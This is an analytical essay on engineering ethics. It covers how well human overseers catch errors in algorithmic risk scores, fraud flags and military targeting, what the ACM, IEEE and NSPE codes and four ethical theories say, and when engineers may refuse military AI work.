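They were good at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. For families that should have been mandatory cases, the wrong score hardly affected the decision to investigate, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators' findings support these choices. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

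Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake, so they rejected wrong flags more often than right ones but still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that staff noticed overstatements at all. Engineers who worry about families being falsely accused by software should find the study less reassuring than its title suggests.

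After the tool arrived, staff investigated slightly fewer black children and slightly more white ones, unlike in courts, where researchers had found a widening racial gap. Among the cases where investigation should have been mandatory, the investigation rate did not seem to vary with neighbourhood poverty.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child. The researchers also didn't vary the working conditions, so they can only suggest why staff did so well. They think it was because call workers had heard the caller, had the access and time to look up the family's full records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Those records showed the history that the faulty program had counted as zero.

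### An example with 10,000 claims

Even a fairly good overseer can miss many errors when a system looks for something rare. Suppose software checks 10,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. An overseer reviews every flag and removes 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
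| All claims | 200 | 9,800 |
| Claims the software flags | 180 | 490 |
| Flags the overseer removes | 18 | 147 |
| Flags that remain | 162 | 343 |

Only 27% of the software's flags are right, despite its apparent accuracy, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. The overseer's review raises that to 32%. It spares 147 honest people an accusation, which is worth doing, but lets 18 fraudulent claims through. Two-thirds of the people still under suspicion are innocent, and an official has now approved the flag against each of them. For half the remaining flags to be right, the overseer would have to remove 328 of the 490 wrong flags, or 67%, without letting more fraudulent claims through.

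An auditor could easily miss this because the overseer has rejected 165 of the 670 flags, almost one in four, which looks like vigorous oversight. Green notes that guidance from regulators treats agreeing with the software too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. But frequent disagreement does not show that the overseer disagrees in the right cases.

The software also missed 20 fraudulent claims, and nobody reviews the claims it doesn't flag. Even the most careful overseer cannot correct this kind of error unless the agency also gives her some unflagged claims.

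Reviewing 670 flags at 20 minutes each takes about 223 hours, or about six weeks full-time for one person. At 20 seconds each, it takes under four hours. In both cases, the agency can report that a person reviewed every flag. But in 20 seconds a caseworker can do little more than read the screen, so she probably cannot remove 30% of the wrong flags unless the errors are obvious. Better software may help more than a better overseer. If the supplier halved the share of honest claims that the software flags, there would be 245 fewer wrong flags to review.

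### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues they share two flaws.

His first complaint is that they assume people can find a program's mistakes, an ability people have not shown. Finding them can be harder than making the decision without the program, because the overseer has to judge both the case and the program. Letting officials override the output does not help much if they override it in the wrong cases. Understanding the program may not help either. He cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and in which seeing how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors.

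The other flaw is that this ineffective oversight can still win approval for a biased system. A city council worried about a biased risk score may accept it once the agency promises that an official will always decide, but the bias remains if the official cannot catch the errors. The promise also shifts blame to the official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a black man after a false face-recognition match. The companies behind the technology and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use the system.

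Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which in *State v. Loomis* (2016) allowed judges to consider COMPAS when sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and raises the court's original worry if it does. This dilemma is a little too simple, because a witness can influence a verdict without determining it, and evidence that matters in some trials may make no difference in another. But judges cannot easily tell how much a score has swayed them, so the court's condition is hard to check.

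Green proposes that agencies be required to justify a system before using it, not that they remove the human and let the algorithm decide. An agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all, which he thinks police face recognition is not. How people and software divide the work would then depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how reliable the software is. Software could do most of the work where the decision follows fixed rules and the software is reliable. People should decide alone where the decision needs judgement and the software is unreliable. In mixed cases people should also decide alone, unless tests show that the software helps them.

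Those tests would cover the people as well as the program. Developers would test how people work with the program, first with volunteers and then with the officials who would use it, and the agency would keep tracking overrides after the launch. The agency would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. In the benefits example, the agency would have to find out that its caseworkers remove only 30% of the wrong flags, and defend that figure in public, before it accused anyone.

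The Allegheny County study is the best evidence against Green's pessimism. He mentions it but contrasts it with research in which wrong advice made experts perform worse. The two findings are compatible, because conditions in the hotline's office were unusually good. Green says that the limits of oversight are an open empirical question, so his evidence is a stronger reason to test each arrangement than to give up on overseers.

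Much of Green's evidence also measures only accuracy. A reviewer who listens to a claimant, gives reasons and signs her name may be worth having even if she makes as many mistakes as the program, because the claimant then has someone to argue with. The Virginia judges who spared young offenders were pursuing an aim the score left out. Green recognises the value of such discretion, but he doubts that officials can exercise it freely once they have seen a score. He cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

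Having elected politicians review an agency's report on a system can fail too. Australia's cabinet approved Robodebt, and the Dutch parliament demanded the strict fraud enforcement that ruined families. Politicians may lack the time or expertise to examine the report, and they may like the system for the same reasons the agency does. Still, a published test of Robodebt would probably have exposed its fault before the letters went out.

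Green would not be satisfied even if human overseers caught every error. A city whose overseers caught every false match, for example, could more easily defend mass face recognition, which would leave people who oppose the surveillance itself worse off.

### Twenty seconds per target

The evidence on overseers in war comes mostly from journalists and anonymous sources, and armies dispute some of it. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The magazine also reported that the main check was whether the target was a man, and that officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify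 terrorists and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the report is accurate, the check could catch only the error of mistaking a woman for a fighter. It would not stop an attack on a man who had the same name as a fighter or had been given a fighter's old phone.

According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Israeli analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. This volume does not by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. Reviewing 100 targets takes 33 minutes at 20 seconds each and 33 hours at 20 minutes each. Five officers could complete the longer review in a shift of less than seven hours, and any army able to bomb 100 targets a day can find five more officers. However, even 20 minutes may be too short to establish who is in a building.

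Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, gave a similar warning in October 2026. She said it is "almost impossible" for an operator to review targets meaningfully for errors when AI selects hundreds of them and time is short (IBTimes UK, *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*). Critics made the same complaint at a Washington hearing a month earlier (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Neither warning measures how many errors operators miss, but both fit the laboratory finding that time pressure increases automation bias.

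Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, told the public that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He also said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, Arab News reports. Both statements can be true, but he did not say how long anyone spends on the final decision. If the software saves time on sorting data, officers could use that time to check the result, unless commanders use the time to strike more targets.

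Officers would not have caught every error even with more time. During the same war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 168 people. A preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part. Either way, an officer who checks a target against the same outdated intelligence will confirm the mistake, however long he takes.

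Some officials now want to drop the human check in certain cases. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Sparrow had predicted this pressure in 2007. The argument is stronger for a drone that has lost its radio link, as often happens in Ukraine, than for a list of buildings an army plans to bomb the next day.

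### Where oversight has worked

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who defend a human in the loop often have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, so he judged it a false alarm and did not report the attack as confirmed. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov later said that his superiors were lucky he had been on shift, and a defence ministry should not depend on that kind of luck.

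Petrov and the Allegheny County call workers both had information that did not come from the machine. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably begin, and the call workers had the caller's account and the family's records. An overseer who sees only the score, or a summary from the same software, cannot discover that the data behind it are wrong. The volunteers in Green and Chen's experiments were close to this position.

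The call workers had also practised making the decision without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, and medical research gives some reason to doubt it. Polish researchers reported in 2025 that doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies became worse at finding them without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced the AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. An agency could still guard against a loss of skill by giving staff some cases without a score every week.

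Asking overseers for a provisional view before they see the score helps only if they have time to form one. The call workers had time to look things up and the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory investigation, and they still rejected about a third of these investigations, so a modest requirement like this does not necessarily stop people from objecting.

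Finally, overseers need to find out when they were wrong, and in many offices they never do. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The screener has to report the weapon, then learns at once that it was a test, and managers can count how many each screener misses. A benefits agency could plant made-up, wrongly flagged claims among the real ones. Caseworkers would then have a reason to keep looking, and the agency would know how many of the software's errors they catch.

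## What professional codes and ethical theories say

None of the main engineering codes mentions human oversight, so a benefits agency that plants false flags to test its caseworkers is doing more than the codes require. But the codes do contain most of the duties engineers appeal to when they object to a system, such as protecting the public and reporting danger.

ACM (2018) wrote its code for everyone who works in computing, and IEEE has one for its members. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. In 1999, ACM and IEEE's computer society adopted a more specific code for people who develop software, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*.

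| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE | 1999 code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | The public good is "the paramount consideration" | "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | The same words as IEEE | Act "consistently with the public interest" |
| Harm | Avoid harm, justify any that is intended, and minimise all of it | Do not injure others "by false or malicious actions" | No general clause | Approve only software that does not reduce quality of life or privacy |
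| Risk | Take "extraordinary care" with machine learning | Be "honest and realistic" in claims and estimates | Approve only documents that meet the relevant standards | Approve only software that has passed appropriate tests |
| Danger | Report signs of risk, and blow the whistle if leaders do nothing | "Disclose promptly" anything that might endanger the public | If overruled and life or property is in danger, notify the client and the proper authority | Tell the appropriate people about actual or potential dangers |

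The codes differ in how serious a danger must be before an engineer has to report it. The engineer who wanted his insurance software to return "maybe" for homes near a boundary could have cited NSPE's rule only if his client's refusal endangered life or property. A family wrongly denied cover might lose everything in a flood, but the software would not have caused the flood, so it is unclear whether the rule applies. ACM's code fits his case better because it requires him to report any sign of a risk that might result in harm. It also requires him to examine the situation carefully first, because misguided reports can do harm too.

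Both of ACM's codes support Parnas's 1985 case against missile defence, though they were written later. The 1999 code lets engineers approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe", and he thought nobody could have that belief about missile defence. Under the 2018 code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible must reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it. An agency can reassess a fraud score while using it, but nobody could have done so with a missile defence system.

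The closest the ACM code comes to requiring human oversight is its clause on fairness, under which even careful decision processes must give people some way to seek redress. Letting a benefit claimant appeal to a human reviewer would satisfy the clause, but it does not require anyone to look at her case before her benefit stops.

None of the four codes appears to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The latest change listed in NSPE's (2026) history of its code is a 2019 clause on treating people with dignity and without discrimination. In Britain, however, the Engineering Council (2026) and the Royal Academy of Engineering updated their joint statement of ethical principles in February to take account of new technology. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) overhauled its code in April, partly because of the rise of AI.

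### Whether the codes allow weapons work

ACM's rule to "avoid harm" permits some work on weapons. ACM defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust", and its examples include "unjustified" injury and "unjustified" damage to property. If a system is meant to do harm, the people responsible must make sure the harm is ethically justified. An engineer who thinks her country is fighting a just war can therefore build missiles for it without breaking the rule, and a pacifist can cite the same rule for refusing.

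The clause also lets the people responsible for the system decide whether its harm is justified, without having to convince an independent board or anyone who might be hit. This is a weak safeguard for a weapon, since the manufacturer and the army both have reasons to find the harm justified.

ACM's booklet on its code of ethics includes a classroom exercise in which Pat, a programmer, is writing the guidance system for a bomb that destroys underground missile sites. Pat doesn't bother to make the system very accurate, because the bomb destroys everything across an area 1,000 metres wide. Pat argues that the code permits intentional harm. ACM calls this a narrow reading and tells students to look for other clauses that would constrain Pat. These include the duties to do high-quality work and to minimise all harm. Both duties count against careless targeting, but they don't settle whether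 Pat should be working on the bomb.

ACM's *Case Study* on automated weapons comes closer to condemning a product. A fictional company, Q Industries, makes drones that watch crowds. After protesters damage some of the drones, the company adds face recognition and then automatic tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. When several governments secretly ask for lethal versions, the company agrees, and some of its engineers resign and prepare to speak out. ACM concludes that the harm is not ethically justified, because the system could suppress free speech and even the non-lethal weapons could subject innocent people to pain or death without due process.

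The ACM says the engineers would be justified in going public, even if they broke their confidentiality agreements. It also says the company would be justified in suing them and that the engineers must accept the consequences, which may discourage those with families to support.

ACM's verdict depends on the details of the case. Q's leaders had ignored the risks of machine learning, and engineers had warned that somebody could replace the tear gas with a lethal poison. A manufacturer that tested its weapon carefully and sold it only for use against enemy troops would avoid most of these criticisms. ACM does not discuss whether the system would have been acceptable if a human operator had approved each shot.

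NSPE's ethics board deliberately avoided ruling on whether engineers should help make weapons more lethal. In NSPE's *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, a hypothetical Engineer Z is designing equipment for loading shells and bombs, which would protect the soldiers who handle them and help the army fire them faster. Z decides to finish the project and asks for a transfer to other work afterwards. The board approves of protecting the soldiers and of asking for the transfer. On making weapons more lethal, it says that Z should follow their own conscience, and that some engineers choose to do such work while others do not. The board adds in a footnote that it "is not deciding on the ethics of war".

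That is probably as far as a society can go when its members include both pacifists and weapons designers. It gives some protection from the charge of being unprofessional to an objector, and just as much to the colleague who takes over the work. More recent AI ethics guidelines do not resolve this. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) lists lethal autonomous weapons among the subjects that such guidelines tend to neglect.

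### When one clause supports each side

Suppose a benefits agency asks an engineer to build a score that ranks claimants for fraud investigation. She can cite ACM's instruction to give priority to the needs of less advantaged people, and her manager can reply that stopping fraud serves the public good. Under the ACM code's privacy clause, nobody should use personal information for a new purpose without the person's consent. Taken literally, the clause would forbid the agency from checking claims against payroll records that employers collected for tax, even if the law allowed it.

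Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) consider this a general failing of codes in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*. A code lists values such as privacy and transparency, but beyond a certain point a designer can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. The right balance depends on the product. An app that checks athletes for doping can reasonably track its users more closely than an app that finds the quickest route to a holiday resort. Because a code does not rank its values, engineers can choose whichever one is easiest to satisfy or supports what they already wanted to do. They may also stop taking the code seriously. The ACM partly agrees, warning that its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

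This criticism goes a little too far, because a code can rule out some designs without ranking every value. The ACM code prohibits prejudicial discrimination based on nationality, among other grounds. A programmer who had to put citizenship data into the Dutch childcare risk model could have cited that clause.

Gogoll and colleagues also doubt that engineers should decide whether a product ought to exist. In their example of a care robot for old people, society decides whether such robots are acceptable, managers decide whether to make one, and a project team decides what it should do. The programmers then choose details, such as whether the robot needs to store video of its patients. If they notice their managers have overlooked a serious ethical problem, they have a duty to check.

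The ACM code gives the individual more authority by making a professional's own ethical judgement the final guide to whether to accept an assignment. The two positions are compatible if managers decide what the company makes and engineers decide what they themselves will work on. But managers do not always make the large decisions. Gogoll and colleagues report that when people asked Google to remove information about them from its search results, an engineer in effect made the final decision on at least some requests by marking them as software bugs, without a final review by the legal team.

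A code also has less force in computing than in medicine, partly because programmers need no licence. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, whom Corrêa and colleagues summarise, adds that doctors share the aim of restoring health and have a long ethical tradition, whereas the market sets the aims of the AI industry. A doctor can refuse to help with an execution on the grounds that killing is contrary to the purpose of medicine, but a programmer would find it harder to make such an argument because the purpose of software is less clear.

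### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, sets out a process meant to connect values to design while a team is planning a system. The team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect, then consults some of those people. It asks what benefits and harms could follow, how the system might affect people's character, and which duties apply. These questions come from consequentialism, virtue ethics and duty-based theories such as Kant's. The team ranks the values it has found and turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test.

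For the fraud score, claimants might say they want the agency to treat them fairly. The team could turn this into a rule that the agency's investigation rate for honest people who have recently moved house must be no more than twice its rate for other honest people. An engineer might then remove address changes from the data. The agency could check the result on a random sample of claims.

A rule like this is much easier to enforce than a duty to be fair, because anyone with the figures can see whether the agency has broken it. There is also a record of who chose the requirements and why, which would help an inquiry into a scheme like Robodebt. But the standard does not determine whether the limit should be two or five, or whether the agency should rank claimants at all, and a manufacturer could follow the same process to build a weapon.

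### The fraud score under four theories

Suppose the agency has 10,000 claimants, of whom 200 are committing fraud. Officials currently use tip-offs and hunches to choose 500 people to investigate. They could instead use the score to choose 500 people, or to choose 1,000.

| | Hunches | Score, 500 investigated | Score, 1,000 investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claimants found | 50 | 150 | 180 |
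| Honest claimants investigated | 450 | 350 | 820 |

Consequentialists compare the outcomes. Using the score for 500 investigations looks better than relying on hunches, because the agency finds three times as much fraud and investigates 100 fewer honest people. If the agency doubles the number of investigations, it finds only 30 more fraudulent claimants and investigates another 470 honest ones. That is worthwhile only if catching one fraudster matters more than sparing about 16 honest people an investigation.

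Flagging people for investigation might be worthwhile if an investigation is a five-minute phone call, but not if the agency stops payments for six weeks. A consequentialist engineer therefore has to find out what the agency does to the people it investigates, whether it will raise their number later, and whether fear of investigation will deter people who need help from claiming it. She would want a caseworker to review the flags only if the improvement in results outweighed the cost of the review.

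Consequentialism explains objections about harm well. It is less able to explain why the Cranfield student objected to machines having authority to judge and punish. A consequentialist can count the distress people feel when a machine judges them, but then the objection disappears if nobody minds, and the student may think machine judgment would be wrong even then.

Kantians ask whether the agency treats claimants as people who can reason and answer for themselves. One influential test, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, is whether a person could in principle consent to how others treat her. She cannot consent to a deception, because she does not know about it. The agency fails this test if it writes that it has found a discrepancy in her claim when it has only a high score. It may pass if it tells claimants about the score, uses it only to decide whom to question, and lets them see and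 answer the evidence. It would no longer pass if officials treated the score itself as proof of fraud.

Kant also asked whether a person could will that everyone act on the same principle. Suppose the engineer tells the agency that she has tested the score when she hasn't. If every engineer did this, no client would believe an engineer's assurance, and the lie would no longer work. This is a good argument against approving untested software, whatever the software is for.

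Kantian ethics is closest to the dignity argument against autonomous weapons and is less useful for objections to error. The caseworker who misread the cleaner's payslip heard her side and treated her with respect, but still wrongly cut her benefit. A Kantian can say that the agency should take care to avoid such mistakes, but the theory has no obvious way to decide whether 350 honest people under investigation is too many.

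Virtue ethicists would begin with the engineer's character. A just engineer would want to know whether the score treats some claimants more harshly than others. An honest engineer would tell the agency how often the score is wrong, and would need courage to repeat this when the manager did not want to hear it. Compassion might lead her to meet some claimants before designing anything. Virtue ethicists would also consider the caseworkers' character, and would say that a score that leads them to think of everyone on the list as a cheat makes them worse people, even if its predictions are accurate.

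A virtue ethicist would care why the agency wants the score. Helping an agency that is trying to be fair is different from helping one that wants to frighten people out of claiming. This helps explain why the interviewee who worked on fraud prevention for a payday lender was troubled by the firm's loans. But two honest and brave engineers can disagree about the same score, and the theory gives them no precise way to settle it. It also accounts poorly for objections to power, since a claimant whose records pass to a harsher government has the same complaint whether a kind or a callous engineer built the database.

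Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the score. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people can reject a principle only on behalf of individuals, so small benefits to many people do not add up to outweigh a serious burden on one. Suppose the 100 extra frauds that the score finds cost €2,000 each. Stopping them saves €200,000, or 10 cents for each of two million taxpayers. A woman who loses €1,200 because the agency suspends her payments for six weeks has a much stronger complaint than any taxpayer would have about losing 10 cents. Her complaint is much weaker if her payments continue while an official checks her file.

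Officials who rely on hunches also burden individuals. They investigate 4.6% of the 9,800 honest claimants, compared with 3.6% when they use the score. If the score lowered everyone's risk of investigation, it would be hard for anyone to object. But suppose 500 of the honest claimants have recently moved house, and the score flags 100 of them. Their risk has risen to 20%, while the risk for the other honest claimants has fallen to 2.7%. The overall average hides this increase, although those who moved have the strongest complaint. They can reasonably reject the score unless moving house is good evidence of fraud and the investigation is mild.

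Contractualism explains accountability well, because it requires the agency to be able to justify its decision to each claimant. It does worse with harms that are small for each person but serious in total. If cameras make a million people slightly less willing to attend a protest, each has only a small complaint, but the country may lose much of its political opposition.

### Whether engineers use codes and theories

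Few people seem to reason in these ways. McNamara and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of the ACM code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, who read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and chose what to do. The researchers told some participants to consider the code, and found no measurable difference between their choices and those of the other participants.

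Corrêa and colleagues treat this result as evidence that guidelines alone do not govern what developers do. It is reasonable evidence that reminding people of a code achieves little, but weaker evidence about a code that someone has studied for years or that an employer enforces. Participants may also have already agreed with most of the code, in which case reading it could not change their answers much. With 168 participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

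Research on other codes is mixed. Gogoll and colleagues cite a researcher who concluded from 57 interviews about business codes that fewer than half of the codes influenced behaviour. A code can't influence people who don't know it, and only about a third of the Cranfield students had ever read one. Corrêa and colleagues describe a study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to act on them. One developer said their responsibility was "to keep the project on schedule".

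Ethical theories do not seem to guide people much better. Hedayati-Mehdiabadi (2022) studied how computer science students made ethical decisions and found that few used the theories they had learned. The study was qualitative, so it does not show how common such reasoning is among students in general. Even experts may not live by their theories. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared ethics professors with other professors on matters such as giving to charity and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved no better overall.

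None of this shows that the codes or theories are wrong. A person can do the right thing for reasons they would struggle to explain. Some engineers, like those Widder and colleagues interviewed, recognise a problem but lack the power to fix it. A code may still help them, because telling a manager that a feature violates a published professional standard is safer than saying it feels wrong.

### Whether an objection needs a theory

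An engineer who cannot say which theory supports her objection may still be right. Philosophers test theories against judgements about particular cases. Most would reject a simple form of consequentialism that allowed a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, because they are surer that the killing is wrong than they are of any theory. John Rawls argued that people should give weight to their "considered judgements", those they make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. People then adjust their principles to fit these judgements, and some of the judgements to fit the principles, until the two agree, which Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Norman Daniels applied this method to medical ethics, and Corrêa and colleagues explain that new situations in that field can change how people interpret the principles themselves.

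Ethical theories also often agree. Robodebt did great harm to innocent people, demanded money from them without evidence, and imposed a burden they could reasonably reject. Officials who knew about the legal problem and kept quiet lacked honesty or courage. An engineer asked to program it could have objected without first choosing between the four theories.

However, intuitions have a poor record in some areas. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and many of the others must have felt strongly that it was wrong. Intuitions can also depend on irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave people pairs of moral dilemmas and found that the order of the dilemmas affected their judgements, and that professional philosophers were no less affected than anyone else.

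Gogoll and colleagues give a further reason for caution about judging technology by gut feeling. A gut feeling is a shortcut that ignores some of the information. It may have worked well in earlier cases, but there is little reason to expect it to work in a situation nobody has faced before. People have long experience of dishonest officials and much less of risk scores, so an engineer's unease about a score might be a sign that something is wrong with it or just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

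An engineer can learn more about her objection by changing one fact at a time. If she objects to software that adds up points for late payslips and missing documents, she can imagine a clerk adding up the same points by hand from a printed card. If that seems fine, she objects to something other than the formula, perhaps the software's secrecy, which publishing the formula would address, or the speed with which the agency can now investigate thousands of people. If the printed card seems just as bad, a human overseer who applies the same points will not help. She can also imagine that the score is never wrong, or that it ranks wealthy taxpayers instead of benefit claimants. If she objects to ranking one group but not the other, she needs to find a relevant difference between them.

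Some objections will survive all these changes, even if the engineer can't explain them further. Such an objection is reason enough for her to ask for other work, and NSPE's board did not require Engineer Z to provide a theory. She needs more than that if she wants the agency to abandon the score or a government to ban it, because other people will bear the consequences. They include any honest claimants whom officials keep investigating on a hunch, and she owes all of them reasons they can examine.

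## Should engineers refuse, and does refusal change anything?

In NSPE's example, Engineer Z finished the munitions project and then asked for other work. Some engineers refuse earlier, on ethical grounds, to build, sell or work on a system, and a few resign. An engineer who refuses only to do the work herself is deciding for herself, but if she also wants her company to turn the customer away, she is trying to decide for her colleagues, the government and the people it protects. She therefore needs reasons they could accept too.

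### Complicity, knowledge and conscience

A person can be complicit in a wrong by helping with it, even if somebody else commits it. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many crews took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had stayed behind. Kutz argues that each airman was still accountable because he had intentionally joined in what they did together. An engineer who tunes a targeting program is in a similar position, though she is much further removed from the harm.

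This applies less clearly to someone who works on a general-purpose AI model such as Google's Gemini. If she makes it better at summarising documents, she helps both office workers and intelligence officers, though she may have meant to help only the office workers. Alex Turner (2026), a research scientist who resigned from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, rejects this excuse in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He argues that people support autonomous weapons if they keep improving an AI model that their company sells to a military that wants such weapons, when the company has no power to restrict how the model is used.

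That argument is strong against colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge not to support these weapons. A colleague who had not signed could reply that, by the same reasoning, whoever sells the Pentagon its electricity is also at fault. Whether that reply succeeds presumably depends on how much the product contributes to killing, which is hard to judge from outside a classified network.

Engineers may also refuse, as Parnas did in 1985, because they know a system's limits better than its buyer does. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October 2026, said that current AI models were "not robust enough" for military and classified work. This worry is not limited to opponents of the military. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, also questioned whether the military was deploying AI too fast to test it rigorously. But an engineer who knows how a model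 fails may not know how officers use it or how often they would err without it. Specialist knowledge gives engineers good grounds to warn people and to refuse to vouch for an untested system, but it does not by itself show that the military should go without the system.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argue in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* for a right of conscientious refusal, the right to refuse to do something because one believes it is unethical. They think this right is clearest where the profession broadly agrees that an act is wrong, so no employer may make an engineer forge test results or pay a bribe. Where reasonable people disagree, as they do about weapons, the two propose a more limited right. An engineer may turn down an assignment on a matter as serious as a threat to human life if the employer can give her other work without serious economic hardship, but she has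 no right to be paid for doing nothing.

This is a sensible compromise for a company with many separate products, but a four-person drone start-up could not carry it out, and even Google might struggle. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from DeepMind in the same month as Kirsch, first worked there on AI for routing electricity through power grids. A company can move someone like her away from military customers, but if it sells all its customers the same model, she may still contribute to military work by working on that model in another team.

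### Elected governments and soldiers' tools

The argument from democratic authority is that voters choose, and can remove, the people who decide which weapons and methods of surveillance are lawful, while nobody elects engineers or technology executives. On this view, a company that withholds its software from a lawful operation replaces the government's judgement with its own, and people who dislike the law should try to change it through elections and the courts.

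Employees who object also lack a mandate within their own companies. About 600 people signed a letter against classified military work at Google in April 2026, while its parent company employs more than 180,000. One organiser claimed "almost total consensus" against the work at DeepMind, according to *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. The signatures cannot confirm this, because about two-fifths of the first 560 signatories, roughly 225 people, worked in the AI division. Some of their colleagues may have agreed but been afraid to sign, and others may have wanted the contract.

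These points count against employees who claim to speak for the public, but they do not show that anyone has to do the work. A pacifist who turns down a job at a missile factory overrules nobody, and a government that wants to force people to work for it needs a law allowing it to. The argument from democratic authority is much stronger against an engineer who stays on the project and secretly sabotages it.

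The word "lawful" is also less reassuring than it sounds. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that, according to legal experts, agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it, with much the same result as the mass surveillance of citizens that several American laws appear to prohibit. Congress may have chosen to allow this, or it may not have closed the gap yet. Voters cannot judge a use they never hear about, and Liguori, an Italian living in London, may have had no vote in American elections.

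Another argument against refusing is that soldiers need the best tools. If Gemini would detect an ambush that other software misses, soldiers could die if it were withheld. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, made the related argument in 2025 that American technology companies had a duty to help the country defend itself. Turner grants, for the sake of argument, that democracies would lose a war without autonomous weapons, but replies that a company can still sell its software for some uses and exclude others.

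The disagreement is partly about facts. Refusing to supply the models deprives soldiers of very little if Kirsch is right that they are not robust enough, but it may do real harm if he is wrong. Independent tests would help settle this, but the Pentagon official Emil Michael has defended rapid adoption on the grounds that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

### When someone else will build it

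Students at Cranfield and in North America argued that refusing is pointless because the company will hire someone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams challenged this argument from replaceability in 1973 with an imagined case. George, a chemist with a family to support and few prospects, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would do the research with more enthusiasm. A simple consequentialist would tell George to take it. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation, even though George would be the one doing the research.

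If Williams is right, an engineer may refuse even when it changes nothing. That protects her integrity, but it doesn't help the people the weapon will hit, so she may still want to know whether she really is replaceable.

The argument that refusal changes nothing because the company will hire someone else is nearly right when an engineer is easy to replace, but wrong when few people can do the work. Suppose 100 engineers work on a targeting system and the company needs two months to replace one who leaves. Over a year, the project loses two of its 1,200 engineer-months, or less than 0.2%. But if only four people know how to make the software run on a military network, and replacing one takes a year, a single departure leaves that part of the work without a quarter of its staff for a year.

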